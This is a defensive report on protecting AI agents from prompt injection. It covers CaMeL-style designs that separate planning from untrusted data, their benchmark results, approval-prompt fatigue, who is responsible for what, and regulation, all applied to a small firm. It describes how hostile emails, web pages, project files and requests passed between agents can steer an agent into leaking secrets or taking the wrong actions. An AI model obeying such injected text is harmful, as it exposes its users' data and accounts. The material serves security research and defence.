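CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, assumes that hostile text will sometimes fool a model. It therefore prevents the text from deciding which actions the agent takes. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle Larkfield's time-zone complaint roughly like this:

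1. A planning model receives the owner's request but not the customer's email. It writes a short program that finds the complaint, extracts the name of the affected calendar, corrects that calendar's setting, restarts the service and posts a note in the team chat.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and passes it to a second model that has no tools. This model returns only the calendar's name.
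3. The interpreter labels the name with its source and a list of who may read it. The labels carry over to anything the program makes from the name.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's policies. One policy might allow text from a customer's email in the team chat but not in a message to an outside address.

The program was complete before the interpreter fetched the email, so a sentence in the email can't add a step that copies files from the cloud account. The sentence could still make the second model return the wrong calendar. To catch that kind of manipulation, CaMeL relies on policies that someone has to write.

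CaMeL's main drawback is reduced flexibility. If a customer sent a list of five faults and the owner asked the agent to fix them all, the planning model would have to write the program without knowing what the faults were. Foerster and colleagues consider the difficulty with such tasks a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and FIDES, a related design that plans one step at a time but hides the results of earlier steps from the planner.

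### CaMeL's results

CaMeL's developers reported in a revised version of their 2025 paper that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as eliminating nearly all attacks. Later tests confirmed the security result but found a larger drop in performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to others, using a modified version of AgentDojo and AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks.

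| Test | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test on AgentDojo, 2025 | Almost none | 77%, compared with 84% without it |
| *SecureClaw*'s test on AgentDojo, June 2026 | 0 of 629 | 30%, compared with 61% for SecureClaw's own system |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent AgentDojo, October 2026 | 0.2%, compared with 12.9% without it | Fewer than without it, with smaller losses for the strongest models |
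| Peters-Gill and colleagues' test on AssetOpsBench, October 2026 | Not measured | 21.6 percentage points fewer on average, and 13.4 fewer for the two strongest models |

The gap between 77% and 30% on the same benchmark is large. *SecureClaw* compared CaMeL with its own competing system and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test. CaMeL's performance also depends on how developers document their tools. Its planning model writes a program before it sees any tool output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output. Missing descriptions could explain CaMeL's low score in *SecureClaw*, though it may have had another cause.

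The drop from 12.9% to 0.2% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against them in 36.1% and 24.6% of cases respectively, while none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Newer models may still need CaMeL, because a fixed set of attacks can't show how a model will respond to an attacker who keeps trying. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite adaptive tests in which attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL's limit on new actions doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

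CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output for a typical AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, the highest cost of the defences compared.

### Newer systems and Chrome's version

The few attacks that still succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test all exploited requests between agents. One agent correctly treated a web page or database entry as untrusted, but then included it in a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as instructions. Protecting each agent separately was not enough. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and no attack in the test succeeded against it. Its average task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was a further 3.2 percentage points below that of ordinary CaMeL.

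CaMeLoT, published in September 2026, checks the whole program before any tool runs. For example, a company could require approval before its agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT can reject the program at the start and give the planning model feedback on what to fix. Its check is deliberately cautious, so it may block some safe programs.

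Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model has no access to the screen, so its plan has to cover every pop-up and error in advance. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a misleading web page to make the agent follow the wrong branch of a valid plan, and the researchers conclude that defences can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

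Google has put part of the idea into Chrome. Parker describes a separate model, partly inspired by CaMeL, that can block any action the browsing agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task, although the limit at launch was simpler than Google's design. Google Cloud says Chrome's auto browse feature for businesses uses the same checker.

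Chrome's design is more flexible than CaMeL but gives a weaker guarantee. The main model still reads the page and chooses the next action, so an attack could succeed if the harmful action looked like a reasonable part of the task. Parker gives no success rates.

Benchmark scores may overstate how useful these systems would be at work. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks that change as the agent works. Most of the defences still completed more than half of AgentDojo's tasks, but those built on GPT-4o did far worse on the changing tasks. Larkfield's agent mostly does tasks that change in this way.

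### How often people read approval prompts

Coding agents traditionally ask the user before they run a command or change a file. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

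Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an automated check blocks risky actions instead of asking the user, stopped 89% of the same commands.

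The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which it turned on by default that month. The fall from 17% to 5% is still good evidence of fatigue, because all the testers had equally little at stake.

Anthropic's other results are less conclusive. In an outside test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. In a separate test by Apollo Research, which used deliberately difficult attacks, the automated check missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had improved it.

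Developers describe themselves as more careful than the experiment suggests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than others, so awareness alone seems unlikely to prevent careless approval.

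Approval prompts are partly to blame when users allow harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files. Approval by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Even an expert can't tell from a script's file name whether it is safe to run.

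### Prompts for rare, high-stakes actions

These results suggest that agents should not ask users to approve every action, but an approval prompt can still be useful before an agent makes a payment or deletes a database. People pay more attention to some decisions than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, and 77% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

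Showing approval prompts less often is not enough, since more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt, and found that fewer prompts helped only when the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. The results depend on how quickly users were assumed to tire of prompts. In the same simulation, a limit on total spending stopped an attack that triggered no approval prompt.

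A useful approval prompt for Larkfield would show the recipient and full text of an email to a new address. The owner might see it twice a week. A hard limit, such as a cloud key that can't delete backups, would protect her even if she clicked without reading.

### Activity logs and fast revocation

Logs help the owner notice a theft and find out what the thief did, though they don't prevent it. They need to record each tool call and its result, and be stored where the agent can't change them. Agents produce so much text that an important entry may be hard to find. Actions an attacker takes through the agent also look like the user's own.

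Revoking credentials ends the attacker's access. Google revoked the Docs worm's access in about an hour, whereas the Drift thief had access for 12 days. Fast revocation requires a list of every credential the agent holds. Revocation can't retrieve stolen data or undo the attacker's changes, so it works best alongside backups and other ways to reverse those changes.

### Who is responsible

Each party controls something that the others can't fix for it.

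| Party | What it can do | A case where this failed |
|---|---|---|
| Users and their employers | Choose what to connect, and revoke access they no longer need | A Vercel employee granted an office tool every permission it requested |
| Add-on authors | Protect their publishing accounts and document what the add-on reads and sends | Cline did not properly cancel an exposed publishing token |
| Registries | Verify publishers and remove malicious listings quickly | ClawHub still offered a malicious skill two months after JFrog described it |
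| Platform makers | Set safe defaults and enforce sandboxes and pins | Four coding agents did not check that they had installed the pinned version |
| Connected services | Offer narrow, short-lived access and verify who is asking | ServiceNow's software accepted an email address as proof of identity |

Red Hat advises plugin authors to have a second person review every change, including changes to written instructions, which automated code checks can't assess. Google's Chrome for Developers (2026) tells developers to use personal data in a tool call only when the tool strictly needs it.

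Platform makers and researchers disagree about how many security decisions users can reasonably be expected to make. Pluto Security found that project files could steer the agent of anyone who used Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. In Pluto's tests, the agent leaked local secrets. According to Red Hat, Anthropic closed Pluto's report because the user had already agreed to trust the project folder.

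Like the trust prompts that Adversa AI criticised, this makes security depend heavily on one click. The platform maker should probably bear more of the responsibility than an individual user, because it can change that default for everyone at once.

### Official guidance and legal duties

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, two rules that Larkfield breaks.

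The guidance sets out tasks for developers, vendors and the organisations that operate agents. It mainly recommends familiar measures: minimum privileges, an approved list of tools and versions, isolation, credentials that expire when the job is done, and logs that the agent can't alter. It also says that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies give no figures for how much each measure reduces attacks. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice.

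The agencies also refer readers to OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, and to the US standards institute NIST. OWASP's top ten risks for agentic applications include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and supply-chain attacks. NIST's zero-trust guidance recommends checking each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside a network, and its AI Risk Management Framework gives organisations a general process for finding and managing risks. All of this guidance is voluntary for most private companies.

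The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a binding law that covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Most of the other duties, including secure default settings and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027.

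The Act would probably cover an agent that a company sells for use on customers' computers, but it covers online services only when they are part of such a product. It largely exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, which would leave out many hobbyists' skills. It is less clear how the Act would treat a skill made up entirely of written instructions.

### What the measures would have saved at Larkfield

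Suppose Larkfield has suffered each of the main attacks in turn: a malicious plugin, a hostile email and the theft of its stored credentials.

| Measure | Loss it would have prevented | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud key that can only restart one service | Stolen bookings, deleted backups and a bill for rented computers | Repeated restarts could interrupt the service |
| A second person's approval for code changes | Altered software reaching the dental practices | A thief could still copy the source code |
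| A sandbox around the agent and its plugin | Theft of the payroll spreadsheet and saved passwords | The agent could still misuse the mailbox |
| Short-lived credentials held by a separate program | Use of a stolen key days later | An attacker could use the key through the agent while it runs |
| A verified publisher and a signed plugin | Installation of a look-alike | The real publisher could release a malicious version |
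| A private list of approved add-ons | Installation of an unreviewed plugin from a search | An approved add-on could load new instructions from the web |
| A design like CaMeL | Files copied from the cloud on a customer's instructions | The email could supply a false detail for a permitted step |
| Approval for email to new addresses | Fraudulent messages to strangers, if the owner reads the prompt | The agent could still send them to existing customers |
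| Logs and fast revocation | Weeks of further access | The thief would keep anything already copied |

A firm with nine employees is unlikely to run its own registry or build a system like CaMeL. Without buying anything, it could restrict the cloud key and require a second approval for code changes.

Larkfield could protect its mailbox by giving customers a separate address for complaints and connecting the agent only to that address. An attacker who took over the agent could then read the complaints, but not the firm's contracts, invoices or the password-reset messages for its other accounts.
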